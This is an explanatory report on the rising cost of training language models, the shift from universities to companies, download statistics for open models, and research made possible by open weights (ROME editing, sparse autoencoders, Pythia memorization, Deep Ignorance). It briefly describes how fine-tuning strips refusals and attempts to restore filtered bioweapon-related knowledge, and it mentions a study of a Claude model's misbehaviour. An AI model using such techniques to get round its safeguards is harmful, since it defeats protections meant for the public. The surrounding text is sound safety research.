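Marin is also less of a university project than it was. Liang is still a professor at Stanford, but Open Athena employs every engineer who works on Marin full-time. The history of the 32-billion-parameter run suggests that this was necessary. With free chips, one engineer and some part-time colleagues were able to train a good model of that size, but they could not have built the software for the next one while also keeping a training run going.

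The donors' interests resemble Google's when it lent TPUs to the students who copied GPT-2. To accept the Huang Foundation's gift, Marin had to adapt all its software from Google's TPUs to the GPUs sold by Huang's company, Nvidia. The software can now run on either, so the team has more choice of sponsor, and Nvidia gains a prominent open project that uses its hardware. Nvidia is also Ai2's partner, so the two main American developers of fully open models both depend on money or chips connected with the same company.

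The foundation's support covers about a year. If it ends, Marin will keep its code, data and forecasts, which anyone else can also use, but another training run of the same size would need a new donor. Ai2 had much steadier funding for over a decade, but still lost some of its leading researchers when its funder began to prefer other kinds of work.

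## Rising training costs and who now makes open models

The GPU time for Marin's largest model would cost about $4.4 million to rent, while the most expensive company runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. As training costs have risen, universities have almost disappeared from lists of the most important new models. Companies have also taken over the development of large open-weight models. In early 2022, according to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), the largest language models free to download were EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B and BigScience's T0. At the end of 2026, the leading open-weight models come from Moonshot AI in China and Amazon in the United States.

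### What a frontier run costs

Companies seldom say what a training run cost, so researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, worked it out from public information about the hardware. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, give estimates for 45 models, each among the ten with the most training compute at its release. The cost of hardware and energy for the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016. (The current version of the full paper uses 41 models and finds the same rate, with a likely range of 2.0 to 2.9.)

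The team first estimated what a developer would have paid for the chips, the servers that hold them and the network that links them. A company can use this hardware again, so they charged each run only for the value the hardware lost in that time. They assumed that progress in chips takes about 28% off the value of an old one each year. In hourly terms:

cost per chip-hour ≈ value at the start of the run × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

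A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware initially loses value. The loss slows as the value falls. For example, if a GPU and its share of the server and network are worth $40,000, each hour of training costs about $1.47 before electricity.

On average, the chips made up 44% of the cost of the final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for the whole development of GPT-4 cost $90 million, compared with $4 million for GPT-3.

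The growth rate is more reliable than the figure for any one model. When the team used public rental prices instead, costs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, but individual estimates were about twice as high because large developers own their hardware or negotiate lower prices. Estimates for models trained on Google's TPUs are the least reliable because Google does not sell the chips. Without those models, costs grew by a factor of about 3 a year.

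Cottier and colleagues also extended the trend. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and its final run cost about $40 million. By the start of 2027, 3.8 years later, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost

$40 million × 2.4³·⁸ ≈ $1.1 billion

That date is now weeks away, and the most expensive known training run cost well under a billion dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record in Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds that it has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to about $400 million. At the forecast rate, it would have risen about eighteenfold. But the chart includes only runs whose cost Epoch can estimate, and companies disclose less than they did. Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. Someone may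 already have spent a billion dollars on a run without announcing it.

### Five years of compound growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, gives a faster rate for cost, 3.5 times a year. Over five years the difference between the two rates becomes very large:

| | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of frontier runs, 2024 study | 2.4× | 80× |
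| Cost of frontier runs, 2026 dashboard | 3.5× | 525× |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 3,125× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 7× |

Epoch does not explain on the dashboard how it arrived at 3.5, but the figure is consistent with the others. If compute grows fivefold each year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it, cost should grow about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49). The 2024 study covered a different period, 2016 to 2023, and included game-playing and image models as well as language models. Epoch AI's compute figure is also uncertain, with a range of 4 to 6 times a year, which compounds to between 1,000 and 7,800 times over five years.

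The last two rows matter most for a university. A lab that spends the same amount on chips every year can do about seven times as much computing after five years. If the computing used to train frontier models has grown 3,125-fold in that time, the ratio between it and the lab's computing is more than 400 times what it was at the start.

The largest public projects have done better than that. Apertus 70B, released in September 2025, took 17 times as much compute as BLOOM had three years earlier, but at a growth rate of fivefold a year, frontier compute would have increased about 160-fold over the same period. The largest run Epoch lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 75 times as much as Apertus. The newest results are moving out of reach for outsiders, though they can repeat old ones at home because reaching a fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. For example,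 nanochat matched GPT-2's score for $48.

### What a university lab can train

Most academics work on a much smaller scale than Apertus. For *$100K or 100 Days*, researchers at Brown University surveyed 50 academics from 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped could use four for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chip. Some waited two or three days for GPUs to become available, and 41% could not spread a job over several machines. The sample was small, and the team recruited it through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack channels, so it may not be typical, but later evidence is consistent with the findings.

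The Brown team then measured what such hardware could do. They timed a few training steps of several known models on different GPUs, tried nearly 3,000 combinations of settings, and multiplied the best times by the number of steps in the original recipes. The table gives the estimated number of days to train models from EleutherAI's Pythia family:

| Model | 4 RTX 3090s (gaming cards) | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
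|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pythia-410M | 35 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Pythia-1B | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

With good settings, four A100s could train Pythia-1B in 18 days, whereas default code would take 41. EleutherAI had used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. The Brown team needed only 72 GPU-days, partly because training software had improved. A well-equipped lab can therefore train a 1-billion-parameter model, but the largest Pythia in the table, slightly bigger than GPT-J, would occupy four A100s for almost half a year.

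Renting eight H100s for the 32 days in the last column would cost about $18,000 at $3 an hour each. Many research grants are larger than that, yet 85% of the respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Their universities preferred to buy hardware, which could be cheaper over several years. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But a training run may need many chips for one month and none for the rest of the year, and a lab can't get that from chips it owns.

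Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a larger survey, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They collected papers about large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and questioned 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. The true figure is probably a little higher, because only about one paper in six gave a number, and 46% of respondents whose answers could be compared with their papers had used more GPUs than the papers reported.

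Universities produced most of this research, with 4,851 papers compared with 1,425 from companies, but academics seldom train large models from scratch. Only 13% of the papers were about pretraining. The rest mostly studied how to adapt finished models or get better results from them, and they used Meta's Llama models most often.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) describes how unevenly money and computing power are spread among American universities. Research spending at the best-funded computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single year, while it hardly changed at the poorest. Shared national machines were meant to narrow such gaps, but from 2014 to 2023 about three-quarters of their computing time went to the most research-intensive universities. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource has now supported about 900 research teams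 and educators. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded the planned $35 million for a permanent operations centre to a team led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The award for the foundation's older supercomputer-sharing programme ends in 2027, so academics cannot yet be sure what they will be able to apply for.

### One notable model in 95

The AI Index takes its counts from Epoch's database of notable models. Companies made 87 of the 95 models from 2025, universities made one, companies and universities together made five, and other organizations made two. Allen and Taufer note that Epoch found no notable models from universities in 2024.

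Epoch's staff choose the models by hand. A model can qualify because it advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or is widely cited. The first criterion favours whoever has the most computing power, so the list can show who leads the field but not who is active in it. Citations also take time to accumulate, and Epoch keeps adding older models, so the academic count for 2025 may still rise.

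Some academic work also falls under other categories. Tsinghua University contributed to four of the 95 models, but the Index credits universities with only one, so it must have counted at least three of Tsinghua's under another heading. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua, and Epoch credits the two jointly with GLM-4.6, an open-weight model. Stable Diffusion would be just as hard to classify, since its method came from a university and its sponsor was a start-up. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) names the protein model ProtT5-XXL as the largest self-supervised model from an academically led team, which makes sense only if BLOOM, a much larger model, is not counted as academically led.

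Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies' share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. In image recognition, industry's models were on average 29 times as large as academia's, according to a summary of their results by MIT's Sloan business school. AlexNet had once put a university ahead in that field.

### Why the downloads look different

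Downloads from Hugging Face seem to show the opposite trend. Longpre and colleagues obtained the site's complete records from June 2020 to August 2025 and worked out what share of downloads went to each kind of developer:

| Developer | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
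| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

Hugging Face (2026) repeats these figures in its review of the year and adds that creating competitive models as an individual "is more accessible than ever before". The review uses the same data, so it does not independently confirm them. The comment is also easy to misread, because very few of the individuals behind those downloads pretrained a model.

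Epoch's list and the download records measure different things. Epoch lists models that changed what AI could do, which are usually newly trained. Hugging Face counts file downloads, and many of the files are someone else's model in a more convenient form. If 40 people download Alibaba's original Qwen model and 60 download a hobbyist's compressed copy, Alibaba's share of downloads is 40%, although it trained the model that all 100 are using.

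Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. It publishes copies of other people's models, converted for LM Studio, a program that runs them on home computers. Together with two similar groups that publish converted copies, it accounted for more than a fifth of all downloads of new models.

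Longpre and colleagues therefore made a second count that credited each download of an adapted model to the developer of its base model. Google, Meta and OpenAI still lost most of their lead, so repackaging does not explain the whole change. Part of the change came from the boom in image models after Stable Diffusion, and part from new Chinese companies. However, the second count tracks developers individually, and by the end more than half of the downloads went to developers outside the top 20, many of which could be small companies.

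Neither way of giving credit suits every case, because each treats all modified models alike. Compressing a Qwen model only makes it more convenient to use, so it seems right to credit Alibaba. But someone who spent weeks teaching Stable Diffusion a new drawing style has made something that its developers did not.

Download counts also favour small tools. One of the most downloaded models, by a user called Bingsu, is a set of small detectors built on YOLO that find faces and hands in generated pictures so that a program can redraw them. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million. Many downloads are also automated. For example, software tests repeatedly fetch Meta's smallest OPT model, though hardly anyone uses it. Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by counting at most one download per user per day and, in some analyses, by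 ignoring downloads of models more than a year old. The second filter also removes older models that people still rely on.

The universities' share in the table stayed near 9% while the companies' share almost halved. Readers of the AI Index would not expect the universities' result. So university models remain in use, even though few are notable by Epoch's standards.

### Who makes the leading open-weight models

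For large language models alone, the results are closer to the AI Index's. *The ATOM Report*, by Lambert and Brand, tracks about 1,500 of these models, leaving out image models, small classifiers and converted copies. It names 24 organizations as the main developers, most of them companies. The clearest exceptions are the Allen Institute for AI and two Chinese developers: InternLM, which comes from a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, and OpenBMB, which has close ties to Tsinghua.

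Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total, twice as many as Meta's Llama. Small models were again the reason for the lead. Six Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had about as many downloads in a month as six competing companies combined.

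Open models rank differently by actual use. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, records how many tokens each one processes. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31% of the open-model tokens there, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27%. If a company downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it, Hugging Face counts one download and OpenRouter records none of that use. Chinese companies were well ahead on OpenRouter, as they were in new adaptations and test scores. The exception was Lambert and Brand's comparison of each model's downloads with a target for models of its size. Two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs.

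At the end of 2026 the most capable open-weight model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models trail closed ones. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

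These gaps are fairly typical. At release, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months; its earlier estimate was three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, even unintentionally, so the private ones are probably the better guide. Labs may also have stronger unreleased closed models, which no such comparison can include.

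Models built by outsiders are further behind. Marin's Snowball, for example, trailed the best open-weight models of similar size by 9 to 15 months, and those models are well below the frontier. Snowball has 67 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026).

Moonshot has business reasons for giving such a model away. Three days after it launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread much further than Moonshot's servers allow. These reasons don't apply to the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none described its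 data well enough to meet the usual standard for open-source AI. Fully open models still come mostly from universities and non-profits.

### Why universities stopped leading

Rising costs are the obvious explanation for the shift from universities to companies, and the two happened over the same period. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) reports that universities still made most of the best-performing models around 2012, when AlexNet's builders needed two $500 graphics cards. In 2022, companies made 25 such models in language and vision, and universities made two. The compute used in the largest experiments grew more than 300,000-fold over roughly that decade. Ahmed told the Financial Times that many researchers had given up lines of work because "they simply don't have the compute or the engineering talent", as quoted in Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial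 Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*.

But a model trained on a public supercomputer can use as much compute as those of some leading open developers and still be much weaker, so the price of the final run cannot fully explain the gap. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 with 4.2 × 10²⁴. Switzerland's Apertus 70B, trained on a public supercomputer, took 6.7 × 10²⁴, more than either. The two Chinese models were among the best open-weight models of their time, while Apertus scored below a 2024 Llama model on tests of knowledge.

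Part of the difference is that Kimi and DeepSeek's models use the more efficient mixture-of-experts design. Much of the rest probably comes from better data, longer post-training and the experiments that taught their developers what works. Those cost money too, and at the companies Denain and Wu studied, most research computing went on work other than final runs. Three months on a large machine covers only a group's final run, the last step of a process that a company has been through many times.

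Universities have also lost researchers to industry. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the *Science* article, about 70% of people with new AI doctorates now go into industry, compared with 20% two decades ago. Companies' hiring of AI faculty has risen eightfold since 2006. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites the same 70% figure in its account of a brain drain, so it is not independent confirmation.

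The loss of researchers is hard to separate from the shortage of chips. Researchers leave for better pay, but also for access to more chips, as Ali Farhadi did when he left the Allen Institute for AI. Their departure makes it harder for those who remain to use the chips they do get, so each problem worsens the other. If a shortage of researchers were the main problem, universities' output of papers should have fallen along with their output of models, but it has held up well.

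Team size fits that pattern better. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4, and Google listed 941 for its first Gemini models. The typical academic project in Hao and colleagues' survey had four active contributors and lasted about four months. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* notes that running a large cluster takes experience in distributed computing, which is rare in a field where doctoral students work alone or in small teams. Marin supports this explanation more directly than any survey. Its models grew from 32 billion to 535 billion parameters after its full-time staff grew from one to ten, though by then it also had far more chips.

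Hundreds of people contributed to BLOOM, which shows that academics can assemble a large team. But they built it in a year-long workshop, and most of them went back to their other work afterwards, whereas a company keeps its team together for the next model.

Universities could hire more engineers if they were rewarded for it. Only 1.5% of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied were about software tools, the kind of work a large training run depends on. Allen and Taufer argue that promotion depends heavily on winning grants, so researchers may choose what is fundable over what they think is most important. They call this a concern that needs testing, and they offer no evidence about model building in particular. Grants have also become harder to get, with the National Science Foundation funding 19% of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26% the year before. A project that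 needs ten engineers for two years and produces one paper is unattractive to an assistant professor.

The incentives also changed because companies began to publish good weights. In 2020, researchers who wanted to look inside a model like GPT-3 had to help build one, and EleutherAI's volunteers set out to do so for that reason. Since LLaMA, researchers have been able to download a better model than any university could train. In the Brown survey, 70–80% of respondents used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running models or training small ones, and only 17% did any pretraining, all of it on models below 1 billion parameters. Many respondents wanted more hardware, but they would waste it by training a new model for a question they could answer with an existing Llama or Qwen. Researchers still need pretraining to study how training makes a model the way it is, because they have to control the training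 data.

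## What these models made possible in research

Four studies of different kinds show what researchers could do with a model's weights and when they needed more:

| Research | Models | What the researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a single fact (2022) | GPT-2 and GPT-J | Weights |
| Separating a model's internal signals into features (2023) | Pythia | Weights |
| Predicting what a model will memorize (2023) | Pythia | Weights, training data and checkpoints |
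| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model (2025) | New models with 6.9 billion parameters | Training data, code and enough compute to pretrain |

### Editing one fact in GPT-J

EleutherAI released GPT-J partly so that outsiders could examine the internals of a capable model. Less than a year later, Meng, Bau and colleagues used the model, along with the full-size GPT-2, to study where a language model stores facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022).

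"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" examined how GPT-2 recalls facts. The researchers ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle", and saved all the intermediate results. They then ran each prompt again with noise added to the numbers for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting the right answer. Keeping the noise, they put back one saved result at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability it restored. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Putting back a single result at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, restored 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts of the middle layers mattered much more than attention.

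The team tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME. It treats a table of weights in one feed-forward part as a lookup table. The key is a list of numbers that represents the Space Needle, and the value is what the table returns for that key. ROME finds a value that would make the model answer "Paris" and writes it into the table:

new table = old table + (new value − stored value) × adjusted key

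Adjusting the key limits the effect on everything else in the table. RWKV-7 updates its memory with a rule of the same form, but ROME's edit is permanent because it changes the model's weights.

Meng and colleagues inserted 2,000 false facts into GPT-J, one at a time. They checked whether the model then gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, whether this held when they reworded the prompt, and whether the model still gave the right answers for similar subjects.

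| GPT-J | Prefers the new answer | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new answer but also made it give that answer for other subjects, a problem ROME mostly avoided. However, each ROME edit works in only one direction. A model that has learned a new city for the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for a landmark in that city. Volunteers also found text from ROME-edited models slightly less fluent than text from models edited by a more constrained form of fine-tuning.

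The editing method has held up better than the explanation behind it. Meng and colleagues soon published a version that edits many facts at once, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a model with a quite different design. But in 2023 Peter Hase and others found, also using GPT-J, that the layer where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to which layer to edit. An edit can succeed in a layer where the model did not store the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

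### Looking for features in Pythia

Researchers who study the inside of a network would like each unit to stand for one thing, but many units respond to several unrelated things, possibly because a model has more concepts to represent than it has units. The model could then represent each concept as a particular combination of many units, called a direction, and use only a few directions at a time.

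Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover these directions from two small Pythia models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the numbers inside a model from a dictionary of features:

internal numbers ≈ c₁ × feature 1 + c₂ × feature 2 + c₃ × feature 3 + …

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes large values in c, so most values in c end up at zero. Pythia-70M represents each token with 512 numbers, and the team's main tests used dictionaries with twice as many features.

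The team automated the scoring because there were thousands of features to examine. GPT-4 read passages where a feature was active and wrote a description of it, such as "legal terms and court case references". A language model then used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. On average, features from the autoencoder scored well above single units and above directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Individual scores varied widely. The first five features in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

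The team also tested whether the features affected what the model wrote. One feature was active on apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to write the "s" that often follows.

OpenAI and Anthropic soon trained much larger autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but later work has weakened the case that features with high interpretability scores reflect what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced Pythia's weights with random numbers. In many settings, the random network's features scored about as well as the trained model's, even though the random network had learned nothing.

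In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Autoencoders of four leading designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The team then trained autoencoders on models from Google and Meta while keeping the autoencoders' features close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normally trained ones. The team used OpenWebText, a dataset two Brown students had built to copy GPT-2, and each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU.

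Developers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are in practice. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple weighted sums trained on labelled examples. The team then made research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) also found no consistent advantage over simple methods. By December 2025 the DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and was choosing methods by how well they did on practical safety tasks, as Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

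Anthropic still uses autoencoders. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the company used their features, among other tools, to study misbehaviour by Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable for studying safety behaviour but says that even a short conversation can produce thousands of active features, many of them about grammar or particular words. The two companies' experiences are compatible, because a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, while an autoencoder can draw attention to something nobody thought to label. Researchers then have to confirm by other means that the feature means what it seems to.

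### Pythia and what a model memorizes

EleutherAI built Pythia for research questions that require knowing what a model was trained on, which neither of these methods does. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. The team trained a second set of eight on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Stability AI provided the chips. By the usual rule, training all 16 models took about 9 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost around $185,000 at the prices in the first section.

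For each model, the team published 154 checkpoints: one from before training, one after every 1,000 steps, and ten from the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest. They also published a tool that shows which text the model processed at each step. Earlier families lacked at least one of these features. The GPT-Neo models, for example, were trained on slightly different data in different orders, so a difference between two of them might not be due to size.

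A second team led by Biderman used Pythia to study whether developers can predict which passages of its training data a large model will memorize. Language models can repeat such passages word for word, including private information, so a developer would want to know this before training a large model and might test a small one first. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They then checked how well smaller models, and early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model, predicted what that model had memorized by the end of training.

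| Predictor | Training compute, compared with the full 12B run | Passages it memorized that the final 12B model also memorized | Share of the final 12B model's memorized passages it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B, early checkpoint | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
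| 12B, late checkpoint | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

If a small model memorizes a passage, the large one almost certainly will too. But a developer mainly needs to find all the passages the large model will memorize, and small models miss most of them. Predictions based on the smallest model would have missed 803 of every 1,000 passages that the 12-billion-parameter model memorized. Predictions became reliable only after most of the training budget had been spent.

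The comparison depended on Pythia's design. The team needed the training text as test material, models of every size trained on the same data so that they could attribute differences to size, and checkpoints for the last two rows. They tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence. Running all the training text through a model once takes about a third of the compute used to train it.

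Newer work on the same checkpoints suggests that memorization may be predictable earlier in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) followed small samples of passages through training. After less than 1% of training, the 1-billion-parameter model was already better at predicting the passages it would later memorize than similar ones. Measuring how strongly each passage influenced the weights further improved forecasts of which passages would be memorized, though the paper tested this on only 128 passages per model.

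Eichin and colleagues could not confirm 10–20% of the memorized passages they took from the 2023 list. They think tiny numerical differences between machines caused the failures, since a passage fails the test if even one token is wrong. They also had to estimate part of each training step, because the public checkpoints do not include the training program's records of past corrections.

Checkpoints also let researchers repeat part of a model's training with altered data. The Pythia team repeated the last 7% of training for four of its models, replacing masculine pronouns in the data with feminine ones. All four then relied less on gender stereotypes in a test about people's occupations, and the largest began to favour the opposite of the stereotype. Comparing two finished models trained on different datasets could not have isolated the effect of pronouns, because the datasets would have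 differed in many other ways.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute used a similar comparison to study the safety of open weights. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so they asked whether a model that had never learned dangerous facts would be harder to misuse.

*Deep Ignorance* pretrained several models with Pythia-6.9B's design on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered data, and others on data filtered to remove documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged 8–9% of documents as suspicious. The stricter filter discarded all the flagged documents, while a milder one used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones late in training. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute. At the measured training speed, each model took about 11,000 GPU-hours, or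 roughly $34,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects, scoring no better than chance when the test did not list possible answers. The team found no loss of general knowledge or common sense. It then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still lagged after 10,000 steps. The best safeguards added after pretraining had lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of those later safeguards.

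There are several limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.
- Someone who can afford 10,000 steps of fine-tuning can probably afford more. The team expects good data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, but it did not test this.
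- The tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the models were weaker than others of their size.
- Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general behaviour. When other groups removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. Apertus's developers also filtered out toxic text, so they may have gained less protection from it than they hoped.

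Researchers could not have run the *Deep Ignorance* experiment on finished company models, because it needs two models that differ only in whether certain documents were removed from their training data, and companies do not publish the version trained on the unfiltered data. By August 2025, several companies had said that they filter dangerous material out of their data, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

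### Which models researchers use

Most studies that use language models do not need this degree of control. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles from all fields for the names of language models. Many of these names have other meanings, and many papers mention a model without using it, so Dunivin trained classifiers to filter out both kinds of false match. A language model labelled the training examples, and Dunivin checked its labels for the main tasks against 150 hand-labelled passages. The classifier for actual use agreed with the language model's labels 89% of the time. The search found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that had used a language model for research, excluding those that used one only for help with writing or similar work.

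Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models from those that used several. Researchers who use one family have usually chosen it as a tool for a particular task, while those who use several are more likely to be comparing the families.

| Share of papers, January–June 2026 | One family | Several families |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
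| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

Among papers that use only one model family, GPT's share has fallen from 80.9% in 2023, and Qwen now accounts for half of the open-weight choices. Dunivin does not think this shift reflects a growing commitment to open science. After adjusting for date and field, papers from Chinese institutions had a 37% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% for papers with no visible link to China. The papers from Chinese institutions were no more likely than the others to use an open-weight model from elsewhere. The pattern is plausible, but Dunivin could find the authors' countries for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone.

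Models built by outsiders rarely appear in these results. Dunivin groups most of them under "other open-weight", which makes up 7% of single-family papers and also includes some company models. An automated count in Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026) found OLMo in the titles or abstracts of 0.18% of recent AI papers, compared with 1.30% for Qwen and 1.92% for Llama. The gap is wide, although titles and abstracts do not always name the models a paper uses, and a paper may name a model without using it.

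A company's model is the sensible choice for many purposes. A sociologist who needs to sort 50,000 interview answers wants the most accurate model that will run on the department's computer. Its training data matter less as long as the sociologist can check the results by hand. Safety researchers also have reason to study models like the ones people use. Using a company's model becomes a problem when a study's conclusion depends on what the model had already learned, as it did when random rewards appeared to teach Qwen mathematics.

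### Whether findings on small models carry over

Pythia's own results are the best argument against relying on small open models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested whether models answer questions better when the relevant terms appear more often in the training data. A clear link emerged about 45% of the way through training in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but it was largely absent in smaller ones. A lab that could afford only the 1-billion-parameter model would have concluded that the effect did not exist. The memorization results also showed that a small model's behaviour was a poor guide to that of a model 10 or 100 times larger.

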